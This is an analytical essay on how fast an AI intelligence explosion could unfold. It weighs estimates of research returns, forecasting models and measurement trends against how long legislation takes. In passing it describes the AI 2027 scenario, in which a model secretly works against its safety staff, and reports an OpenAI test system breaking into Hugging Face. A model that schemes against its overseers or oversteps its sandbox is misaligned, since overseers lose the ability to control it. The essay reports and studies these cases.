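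A fast start also makes low values of $r$ less reassuring. With an $r$ of 0.7, successive doublings of software efficiency would take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress would slow throughout, but software would still become about 30 times as efficient in ten months. Eth and Davidson thought this might be similar to the yearly progress of leading AI systems in 2025, which also benefited from more chips and more money. So even without an intelligence explosion, people could face a year of rapid change in systems that can already do an AI researcher's job.

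An $r$ of exactly 1 seems unlikely to occur by chance, but Eth and Davidson suggested that people might keep it near 1. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments imposed restrictions when infections were high and lifted them when infections fell. Governments might similarly restrict AI research when it seemed too fast and ease the restrictions when it seemed too slow. They would need to know the pace of research while it was changing.

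How far an explosion would go is a separate question from whether it would start. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden accounted for the initial speed-up, the loss from many researchers working in parallel, and the distance to the ultimate limits of software. According to a summary of the paper, they guessed that such an explosion would have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. In the first case, a law drafted in January for that month's AI systems would have to cover, by December, systems that would otherwise have been three years away.

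### Where the estimates of r come from

AI does not yet do all AI research, so researchers estimate $r$ from research done by humans. They compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew, usually measuring effort by the number of researchers.

The research group Epoch AI estimated an $r$ of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also reported Epoch's estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard type of optimisation problem) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. A later estimate for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, was 1.89. Most of these estimates are above 1, though many of the ranges extend below 1.

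The estimates for image recognition and language models measure how much computing it takes to train a program to a given standard, but the loop depends on how much it takes to run one. Chess programs and image classifiers are also very different from systems that do research.

Counting researchers causes a more serious problem. Between 2012 and 2022, the number of AI researchers grew, but they also had more computing power every year and used it to run larger experiments. Some of the progress that these estimates credit to researchers therefore came from the extra chips. If the number of chips had stayed the same, the same people would have found less, and $r$ would have been lower.

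### Chips, training runs and data

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, raised a similar objection in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. He thought automating research effort would be useful but would not produce enormous progress by itself, because AI researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. Davidson agreed that this was the strongest objection and hoped it might stop a software intelligence explosion fairly early.

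The usual reply is that better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model, a company can run twice as many. This works as long as experiments on small models predict the results in large ones. Where they don't, researchers have to test an idea at full scale, and a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

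Training runs are another obstacle, because each new generation of AI can take months to train. Eth and Davidson answered that efficiency gains could shorten these runs. But a company that doubles its training efficiency has to choose between halving the length of a run and training a more capable model. Companies have tended to prefer more capable models, so AI research may speed itself up more slowly than it could.

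Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought real-world data would be the limit. A system can reason perfectly from wrong assumptions, and more thinking won't correct them. Davidson replied, according to Transformer, that AI research is a special case because the companies already produce the relevant data when their staff do research. This is a good answer for AI research but not for medicine or manufacturing, where someone has to find out what happens to a patient or a machine.

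Erdil also told Transformer, apparently in the summer of 2025, that AI models were "very far" from doing fairly simple software engineering by themselves. Within about a year, AI companies were reporting otherwise. His argument about chips doesn't depend on that judgment, and it remains unsettled because no company has yet fully automated its research and seen whether its chips hold it back.

### Two conditions instead of one

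These calculations assume that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pointed out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, therefore divided research into tasks and separated two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing. A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

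If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and then waits for people to do the rest. Improving only capability lets AI do more and more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the AI workforce doesn't grow while each new idea is harder to find than the last.

The efficiency condition is close to Eth and Davidson's $r$, except that it concerns the computing needed to run AI instead of to train it. Tadepalli combined four estimates and concluded that a given amount of computing was doing about 2.5 times as much AI work each year as the year before. The number of researchers at leading companies was growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The natural logarithms of those growth factors are about 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio is 1.07.

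Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of all AI research tasks. Tadepalli instead used time horizons, which are measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the time horizon covers about 60 percent of the work that was still too long for AI. Tadepalli assumed that real AI research has the same mixture of short and long tasks, counted only the 46 percent of the trend that an earlier study had attributed to better software, and arrived at 3.45.

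Both figures are above 1, so the central estimates imply an explosion. But the 95 percent intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Efficiency alone fell short in 37 percent, capability alone in 7 percent, and both in 7 percent.

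The 49 percent figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, so it should not be read as the chance of an intelligence explosion. The more useful result is that 45 percent of the uncertainty comes from how fast AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

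Tadepalli's calculation leaves out several factors that could change its answer in either direction. It omits companies' need for computing power to run experiments and train new models, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. It counts AI that chooses research directions better than the best people only as an efficiency gain, so it can't show an explosion caused by superhuman judgment. In the calculation, people also always do some of the tasks, so it can't describe what happens after full automation.

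Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compared AI research to picking apples, with AI able to reach only up to a certain height. The comparison suggests that early results could mislead, because a company that gives AI all the work within its reach will see a burst of progress that ends when only harder work is left, however many AIs it uses. *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and other colleagues, separates capability from efficiency, as Tadepalli did, but tries to measure directly how each responds to research. It requires fewer assumptions about how research works, though Tadepalli thinks it makes less use of past data.

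### Why progress probably never goes vertical

Researchers who find that $r$ is above 1 usually conclude that AI software would, in theory, become infinitely efficient within a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this mostly comes from the choice of formula. The usual models take the form

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p,$$

where $A$ is the level of AI software, $k$ is a constant and $p$ is slightly above 1 whenever $r$ is. (Ord writes $r$ for the exponent, which is a different quantity from the returns to research.) In this formula every improvement helps with the next one immediately. In practice someone has to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can help to build its successor. Ord calls the time once round this loop the generation time.

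If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, progress can't become infinite by any particular date, however large the improvements are. Suppose each generation takes a month and its score is the square of the previous one's. Starting from 2, the scores over the next four months are 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The doubling time keeps shrinking, so the growth is faster than exponential, but the score is finite every month.

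Growth reaches a vertical limit only if the generation time approaches zero fast enough. If generations take 1 month, half a month, a quarter of a month and so on, they all fit within two months, so even a small fixed gain per generation is enough to reach infinity in that time. If they take 1 month, half a month, a third of a month and so on, the total time eventually passes any figure, although it takes more than 12,000 generations to reach ten months. No fixed gain per generation, however large, can then reach infinity in a finite time.

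Ord thinks the generation time will hit a floor. Different parts of the loop take very different amounts of time. An AI system can rewrite the program that lets it use tools in seconds, but that program is a small part of what makes it good at research. Finding a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He expects an explosion to pass through four phases:

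- People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
- AI takes over more of the work, and each generation takes less time. Growth is faster than exponential.
- The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
- AI approaches some upper limit, and progress levels off.

AI progress could stop far short of perfect intelligence. The best possible neural network might be much worse than a design nobody has tried, and AI might run out of training data before neural networks reach even that limit.

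Ord's argument is mathematically convincing but not very reassuring about timing. If the floor were one month per generation, and AI reached that pace with each generation twice as good as the last, it would improve about 4,000-fold in a year without approaching a vertical asymptote. The public would experience the second and third phases in much the same way whether or not the curve was heading for infinity.

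Ord's paper also gives outsiders a new measure to watch, the time between generations of AI. If each generation arrives sooner than the last, the loop is speeding up, and if the gaps stop shrinking, progress may have reached machine speed. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. But he shows that no finite amount of data can prove that a process will explode, because that depends on what happens later. For example, if some measure of AI grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but continuing the pattern would never take it to infinity in a finite time.

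### The warning of September 2026

Twenty-two researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* in September 2026. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They argued that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, and that heads of government urgently needed to prepare.

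Their calculation uses the same $r$, for which they took central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from studies of three areas of AI research, according to 董 in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. If AI did all the research and those returns continued, progress could speed up tenfold within about a year and a half. At that speed, a year's progress at the 2026 rate would take about five weeks.

In the worked example, where the first doubling takes six months, progress becomes ten times as fast after 1.6 years if $r$ is 1.9 and after 4.1 years if it is 1.2. The published figure is therefore at the fast end of the range, unless AI research gets a large boost as soon as AI takes over. The researchers expected such a boost. They estimated that one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the few thousand people who now work on the most advanced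 systems.

InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the 22 researchers thought hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. Sceptics raise the same three objections, but the two groups disagree about how likely these obstacles are to be enough. The researchers thought preliminary evidence suggested that the loop could overcome at least the last two.

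The paper's author list strengthens the claim that informed people take the possibility seriously, but it adds much less support for the estimate of $r$, which is based on the same historical data as before.

### What measurements show

Researchers cite METR's time horizon more often than any other measurement. According to METR's January 2026 figures, which Tadepalli used, the time horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. A self-accelerating process would produce a shrinking doubling time like this.

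More money would also produce this trend. The number of people at leading AI companies more than doubled each year in this period, and the companies bought far more chips. If only 46 percent of the trend came from better software, the time horizon would have doubled about every nine months on a fixed stock of chips, instead of every four. The trend doesn't show how much of that software progress came from AI helping with research.

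The time horizon has also become harder to measure. METR's tasks take a skilled person at most about 16 hours. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above that level were unreliable. Even with longer tasks, the measure would have another limit. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails, which is infinite for a machine that never fails. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but it might still be unable to learn on the job or have an original idea.

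Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that it had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. On this measure, progress sped up once and then stayed at its new speed, whereas in an intelligence explosion it would keep speeding up.

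That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a steady rise on one scale can be an accelerating rise on another. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen by roughly the same number of points each year. The rating is the logarithm of a program's odds of winning, so those odds have grown exponentially. Nobody knows which scale is the natural one for general ability. The Epoch index can show that progress changed speed in 2024, but a steady score since then doesn't rule out a growing effect of AI on research.

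AI companies have more direct evidence, though they gather and publish it themselves. Anthropic said that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code it accepted in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. But code is only part of research, and people may have chosen what to write and checked whether it worked. Anthropic also reported that by August 2026 AI was completing 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely did research tasks that would take its staff days.

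Anthropic arrived at 26 percent by dividing its work into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time it took, and rating how far AI had automated it. The company used its own AI models for the ratings and did not publish the task list or the individual scores, so outsiders cannot repeat the exercise.

The figures allow a rough check on Tadepalli's capability estimate. If time horizons doubled every 131 days and each doubling covered 60 percent of the remaining work, the share that still needed people should have fallen by about two-thirds in five months. Anthropic's share fell by only a quarter, from 99 to 74 percent. Replacing the rate inferred from time horizons with this slower one lowers the result of Tadepalli's formula from 3.45 to about 0.96, just below the level needed for an explosion. Five months of data from one company aren't enough to settle the matter, and Anthropic's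 standard for a system leading a task may be stricter than METR's, which requires a system to complete a task only half the time. But the capability condition looks less certain to hold than the central estimate suggests.

### AI agents as researchers

A company may overrate its own automation, so outside researchers' assessments of AI's work are useful. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished pieces of work for NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions reviewed the two results and rejected both.

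The test covered only two cases, so it is weak evidence of how often AI research succeeds. But it shows how AI could write most of a company's code while people still do most of its research. The agents could build and run experiments but couldn't turn them into findings that experts accepted. If AI's research judgment improves much more slowly than its engineering, people will slow the loop in the way Tadepalli described.

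Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress, which is consistent with the 26 percent figure. Suppose AI does 26 percent of the work instantly, and the staff spend the hours they save on everything else. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, it goes 1/0.74 times as fast, or about 35 percent faster. If the company can partly replace one kind of task with another, as Tadepalli assumed, the pace could at most slightly more than double, and that would require unlimited chips.

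By the same arithmetic, research that has not yet doubled in pace may still be close to a much larger speedup. With fixed proportions, going from 1 to 26 percent automation raises the pace by about a third. At 50 percent the pace has doubled, at 90 percent it is ten times as fast, and at 99 percent it is a hundred times as fast, if the supply of chips keeps up. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks. A company that checked only whether its pace had doubled could truthfully report for years that it had not. If AI's share then rose from 50 percent by five percentage points a month, the company would go from double to ten times its original pace in eight months. The last tasks will probably be the hardest to automate, which would slow the rise and give outsiders longer to react.

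## 2024 to 2026: the claim that it could take about a decade

Since 2024, several writers have argued that AI could fit about a century of progress in science and industry into roughly ten years. Most people would feel a Singularity through changes in medicine, machines and jobs, which depend on the pace of science and industry as a whole and not just on the pace of AI research.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that "powerful AI", which he summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", would bring the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years. Because building hardware and running experiments take time, he rejected the idea of "the Singularity", which he took to mean that AI would transform the world in seconds or days.

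In March 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, extended the claim to technology as a whole. It argued that once AI can do the work of human researchers, a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably reach that point within twenty years, and perhaps within ten.

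### How much research a century of progress takes

The world's research workforce grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research capacity could grow much faster, because the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends would let companies run about 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. This growth adds little to the world's total research effort while AI's share is small. Once AI contributes as much as all human scientists combined, it would account for nearly all the growth in that total.

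As in the models of AI research, extra effort brings diminishing returns, because researchers duplicate one another's work and easy discoveries tend to come first. By one estimate that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, research effort grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technology kept advancing at roughly the same rate. They put both effects into one formula:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha S^{0.75} A^{-2.4}$$

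Here $A$ is the level of technology, $S$ is research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. The left-hand side is the rate at which technology grows. To find out how much research a century in a decade would need:

1. Technology has to advance ten times as fast, so research effort must first rise by a factor of $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5.
2. Discoveries then get harder ten times as fast too. Effort that grows 4 percent a year sustains the normal pace, so ten times that pace needs growth of 40 percent a year, which is about 29-fold over the decade.
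3. Multiplying the two gives an increase of about 620 times.

Research effort would therefore have to nearly double every year for ten years, which is far below the estimated growth of 25-fold a year. With Tadepalli's figure for efficiency, 2.5-fold a year instead of tenfold, AI research effort would still grow about sixfold a year, well above the required rate.

The argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion either. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, AI matches human researchers only after training runs have stopped growing, and AI research never becomes self-accelerating. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years, which is equivalent to more than 300 years of progress under the formula.

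In this calculation, "a century of progress" means a fairly modest improvement in technology, to about 3.5 times its starting level. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure technology by how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, and assume that this normally grows by 1.25 percent a year.

The formula treats research as pure thought, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold to allow for laboratories and physical work. They write that even their cautious projection would supply ten billion-fold growth, but their table gives ten million-fold. The error matters little, because the lower figure is still a thousand times what they need.

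In a more damaging footnote, they consider what happens if extra researchers become less and less useful because the remaining experiments must be done in sequence. Under the formula they try, ten million times the research effort makes technology advance only about 13 times as fast, even if discoveries never get harder. They concede that if discoveries do get harder, a century of progress in a decade is no longer a clear result. The forecast therefore depends on what millions of times more research effort would achieve, and the historical record covers an increase of only about twenty times.

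### 1925 to 2025 on a ten-year calendar

To convey what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything discovered between 1925 and 2025 had been discovered in the ten years after 1925. Each year of history would then take about five weeks. The last row of the table applies their rule to a more recent event.

| Event | Actual date | Date on the compressed calendar |
|---|---|---|
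| Discovery of nuclear fission | December 1938 | mid-1926 |
| First test of an atomic bomb | July 1945 | early 1927 |
| First people on the Moon | July 1969 | mid-1929 |
| First iPhone goes on sale | June 2007 | spring 1933 |

If events had happened ten times as fast, the Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a very different and riskier course.

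Elections would still come every four years. Americans voting for president in November 1928 would have the technology of mid-1963, and by the next presidential election they would have that of mid-2003. The Moon landing, the personal computer and the World Wide Web would all arrive between those elections. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point with another version of the exercise, in which the century lasts a full hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

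People living through such a decade might think of it as a run of extraordinary years and never notice a break with the past. Each year would bring roughly as much new technology as the ten years from 2015 to 2025, and someone who slept through those years would have woken up to a mostly familiar world with better phones, more electric cars and chatbots.

In his 2025 essay, Altman argued that people quickly get used to advances in AI. They were amazed that it could write a beautiful paragraph, and soon asked when it would write a beautiful novel. "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he wrote. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. He also asked readers to think about how a forecast of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020, and to compare that with what those five years were actually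 like.

That comparison supports Altman's claim that people get used to things quickly, but not his further claim that the change would be manageable. In the same essay, he considers AI doing a decade's worth of research in a month and expects whole classes of jobs to disappear. On the compressed calendar, Kennedy would have only 20 minutes, however smoothly technology had advanced until then. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accused Altman of trying to convince people that everything would be fine when by default it would not be.

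If Altman is right about how the singularity would feel, ordinary people judge the speed of change poorly because they compare the present with last year. They could judge it better by writing down what they expect from the next five years and checking it later.

### Months instead of years

A decade is slow compared with the scenario in *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). The scenario follows a fictional company called OpenBrain almost month by month and describes how much people outside the company know.

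| Date in the scenario | Inside OpenBrain | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | AI makes research on algorithms 50 to 100 percent faster | AI is the next big thing, but people disagree about how big; 10,000 protest in Washington |
| January 2027 | A new model triples the pace | Very little, because the company does not release the model |
| March 2027 | AI writes code better than the best programmers, and far faster | Very little |
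| June 2027 | Each month brings a year of progress in algorithms | Most people, including politicians and journalists, underestimate the pace |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain keeps its best model for itself | The company announces AGI and releases a weaker model |
| September 2027 | A newer model is better than any person at AI research, and safety staff find signs that it is working against them | Nothing about this model |
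| October 2027 | Worried researchers ask to stop using it | A whistleblower's leak appears in the *New York Times* |

If the race continues, AI becomes much better than the best people at every intellectual task in December 2027. By then the public has had five months' notice from the July announcement and two from the leak. The British government's testers are no better informed, because OpenBrain promised to share its models with them before deployment but defined deployment as release to the public.

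In this story, the public is alarmed about AI for at least a year but doesn't find out what OpenBrain has built until there is almost no time left. By July, 60 percent of Americans disapprove of the company. After the leak, Congress issues subpoenas, and a fifth of Americans call AI the country's most important problem.

A story this detailed is very unlikely to come true exactly. Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. At publication, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for an AI that could outdo the best programmers was 2030. The median can be later than the most likely year because each later year can be less likely than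 2027 while all the later years together are more likely.

In the scenario, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. Under the scenario's estimate of its own uncertainty, this period could plausibly be up to five times shorter or longer, which gives a range from ten weeks to five years. Five years would include at least one US presidential election.

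In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If everything after April 2025 stretched in that proportion, the superhuman programmer would arrive around March 2028, and AI would surpass people at everything around May 2029. The group also admitted in a reply to a reader that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. The speed-up it had assumed for then came closer to the end of the year.

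The AI Futures Project nevertheless moved its forecasts earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. By this he means an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. The project shortened its timelines slightly again in its next update. So progress had been slower than in the scenario but faster than the forecasters had come to expect.

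These grades provide little evidence about the part of the scenario that matters most for public warning, the steep acceleration that starts in 2027. The group graded its own predictions, and those for 2025 and 2026 mostly extended existing trends.

### Four things that could slow it down

At the other extreme, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use those products are separate stages, each with its own speed limit. Whether the change takes months, a decade or several decades depends largely on four possible limits.

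The most widely accepted limit is the time experiments take. Cells take days to grow, animal studies take months, and human trials can take years. Amodei therefore doubted that AI could deliver a century of progress in biology in one year, although he thought a thousand years of progress in five to ten years might be possible. He thought AI could run many lines of research at once, but that each would need a minimum number of experiments, done one after another.

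His case for a tenfold speed-up is that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that they depend on skill more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. This example benefits from hindsight, because biologists have also neglected many ideas that would have led nowhere, and often they can only find out which is which by experiment.

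MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and put millions of years' worth of thought into designing the rest. They also point out that average progress can be fast even if medicine does not advance, provided that mathematics and computing advance very quickly. That is true, but people waiting for a treatment would not notice the average. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, did in one year what laboratory methods would have taken 80 years to do. Medicine did not advance by 80 years, because finding a protein's shape is only one step towards a drug.

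Factories set a different kind of limit, because machines that can build more machines could multiply exponentially. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that advanced factories and power stations take about one to three years to build, although Tesla finished a car factory in Shanghai in ten months. If automated factories could build copies of themselves in two years, and their owners used three-quarters of them to do so, the number of factories would double about every two and a half years and grow about 16-fold in a decade.

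They calculate that robots could multiply faster still. A $100,000 robot that works five times the hours of a $50,000-a-year employee could pay for itself in under six months, and its owner could then buy another. This assumes that the price of the work doesn't fall as robots become plentiful. The robots also don't exist yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person, and expected a gradual start.

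Industrial growth would be visible, since nobody can hide thousands of new factories. *AI 2027* has the fastest schedule, but it doesn't depend on that growth. Its AI systems improve mainly through better software on existing chips, which would make their progress the hardest to see from outside.

Regulation slows medicine more than it slows most fields. Amodei thinks drug trials take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. A trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large, which supports his view. He notes that regulators approved Covid-19 vaccines in nine months, and argues that two months would have been enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a key American meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator has to announce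 such meetings at least 15 days ahead. But even a very effective drug against ageing would need years of testing to show that it makes people live longer.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to weaken rules that cause delays elsewhere, because a country that waived its permit requirements could soon contain most of the world's industry. This is plausible but not inevitable, since the European Union has restricted genetically modified crops for decades while American farmers have grown them on a huge scale. Regulation also gives the public time, but it does so mainly by delaying products, and an AI company generally needs no official approval to use its own model for research.

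Adoption is the limit Narayanan and Kapoor stress most. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan notes that electric power took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise them around it. Prospect describes two of the pair's more recent examples. AI that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, has often failed when hospitals have used it. Self-driving cars have taken far longer than expected because so many unusual things happen on roads.

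These examples are good evidence about hospitals and roads, where mistakes can kill people. They are weaker evidence about ordinary office software, which a company can update for hundreds of millions of users overnight. They are weakest as evidence about AI companies, which can adopt their own systems before anyone else has heard of them. The scenario in *AI 2027* requires only one company to do this.

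In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. If so, society could concentrate on controlling deployment and worry less about the speed of research. But the OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was still in a test environment, which shows that a system in development can cause harm outside the company before anyone decides to release it.

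*AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a different objection, that effects may be gradual at first but not stay gradual. Slow adoption could even make the change harder to notice. People judge AI mainly by what they see at work and at home, so if hospitals and offices take twenty years to change, most people will see a twenty-year change, however quickly the systems inside AI companies are improving.

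### How long a response takes

The European Union's AI Act, the first broad law on AI from a major power, gives a realistic idea of how long legislation takes. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Negotiators agreed on the main points in December 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024. In August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

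The proposal had no specific rules for such models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to write much of that part of the law while the technology was changing. On the compressed calendar, a law proposed at the start of 1925 that took as long would take effect in the spring of 1930, when technology would have reached the level of about 1978.

| Length of the change | American presidential elections during it | Latest date to propose a law as slow as the AI Act |
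|---|---|---|
| Ten years | two or three | 4 years 9 months after the change begins |
| Two years | one or none | 3 years 3 months before it begins |
| Six months | usually none | 4 years 9 months before it begins |

The table's timings are optimistic because they assume that a law is useful even if it arrives on the last day. In the ten-year case, a public that took four years to recognise the change would still have nine months to get a proposal started. In the other two cases, the law has to be under way before there is any change to recognise. An election also only chooses the people who might act, and they then need time to act.

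Governments can move much faster when they already have the powers they need, as they did when they closed schools and businesses within days in March 2020. In *AI 2027*, the American government sets up a committee to oversee OpenBrain in the same month as the leak, but company leaders sit on it too and the evidence is still in dispute. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers might help governments make better decisions quickly. But people would still have to read the advice and agree on what to do, and the advisers could not make an election happen sooner.

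The time available also depends on when the change begins. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) says that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be considerably further off. It asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in about 2027. If powerful AI does arrive within one to two years, Amodei's 2024 forecast that a century of progress in biology could be compressed into five to ten years would have that period end between about 2032 and 2038.

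Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at only about 6 percent. But if Amodei's early dates are right, there is little time for delay. If a law proposed at the end of 2026 took as long as the AI Act, it would come into effect in the spring of 2032, around the end of his shortest schedule.

The September 2026 warning by Hinton and 21 other researchers implies a tighter limit, because the tenfold speed-up they described could come within about a year and a half of AI taking over all AI research. For a law as slow as the AI Act to be in force by then, legislators would have to propose it almost four years before AI took over, when people would still be arguing about whether that would ever happen.

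## Whether economic statistics would show it, from the Industrial Revolution to 2026

People could agree more easily on a law years in advance if official statistics already showed the change coming. Governments publish figures on output, jobs and pay every month or quarter. The Industrial Revolution is a good test of whether such figures would give a warning, because it changed how people lived more than any economic event since farming began, and historians have since estimated what the figures would have been.

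### Britain from 1760 to 1830

Nobody regularly calculated Britain's output during the Industrial Revolution. In 1962 the historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates in which growth sped up sharply after 1780. In the 1980s Knick Harley and Nick Crafts argued that these estimates gave too much weight to cotton and iron, the industries that grew fastest, and estimated much slower growth.

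| Period | Growth in output per person, Deane and Cole | Growth in output per person, Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | about 0% a year | about 0% a year |
| 1780–1801 | 1.1% a year | 0.35% a year |
| 1801–1831 | 1.6% a year | 0.5% a year |

Crafts estimates that British output per person rose by only about a quarter in the half-century after 1780. The price of wheat more than doubled between 1798 and 1801, after bad harvests in wartime, so even someone with perfect accounts could hardly have picked out the trend. Growth per person peaked in the mid-nineteenth century at only about 1.25 percent a year. Some historians now think the British economy owed its lead more to shrinking less often than to growing faster. That would have taken even longer to confirm, because people would have had to wait long enough to see that slumps had become rarer.

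Economists writing during the Industrial Revolution expected growth to end. Adam Smith described in 1776 how dividing work into small steps made pin-makers far more productive, but he thought a country would eventually become as rich as its land and situation allowed, and that wages and profits would then both be low. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population would always grow until food was short, keeping most people poor. David Ricardo thought in 1817 that farmers would have to use worse and worse land, until profits were too low for anyone to invest. Malthus's theory fit the preceding centuries fairly well, but it stopped fitting around the time he published it.

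The change also went a long time without a name. French writers were comparing it to their own political revolution by the early nineteenth century, and Friedrich Engels wrote of an "industrial revolution" in 1845. The term became common in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject appeared in 1884.

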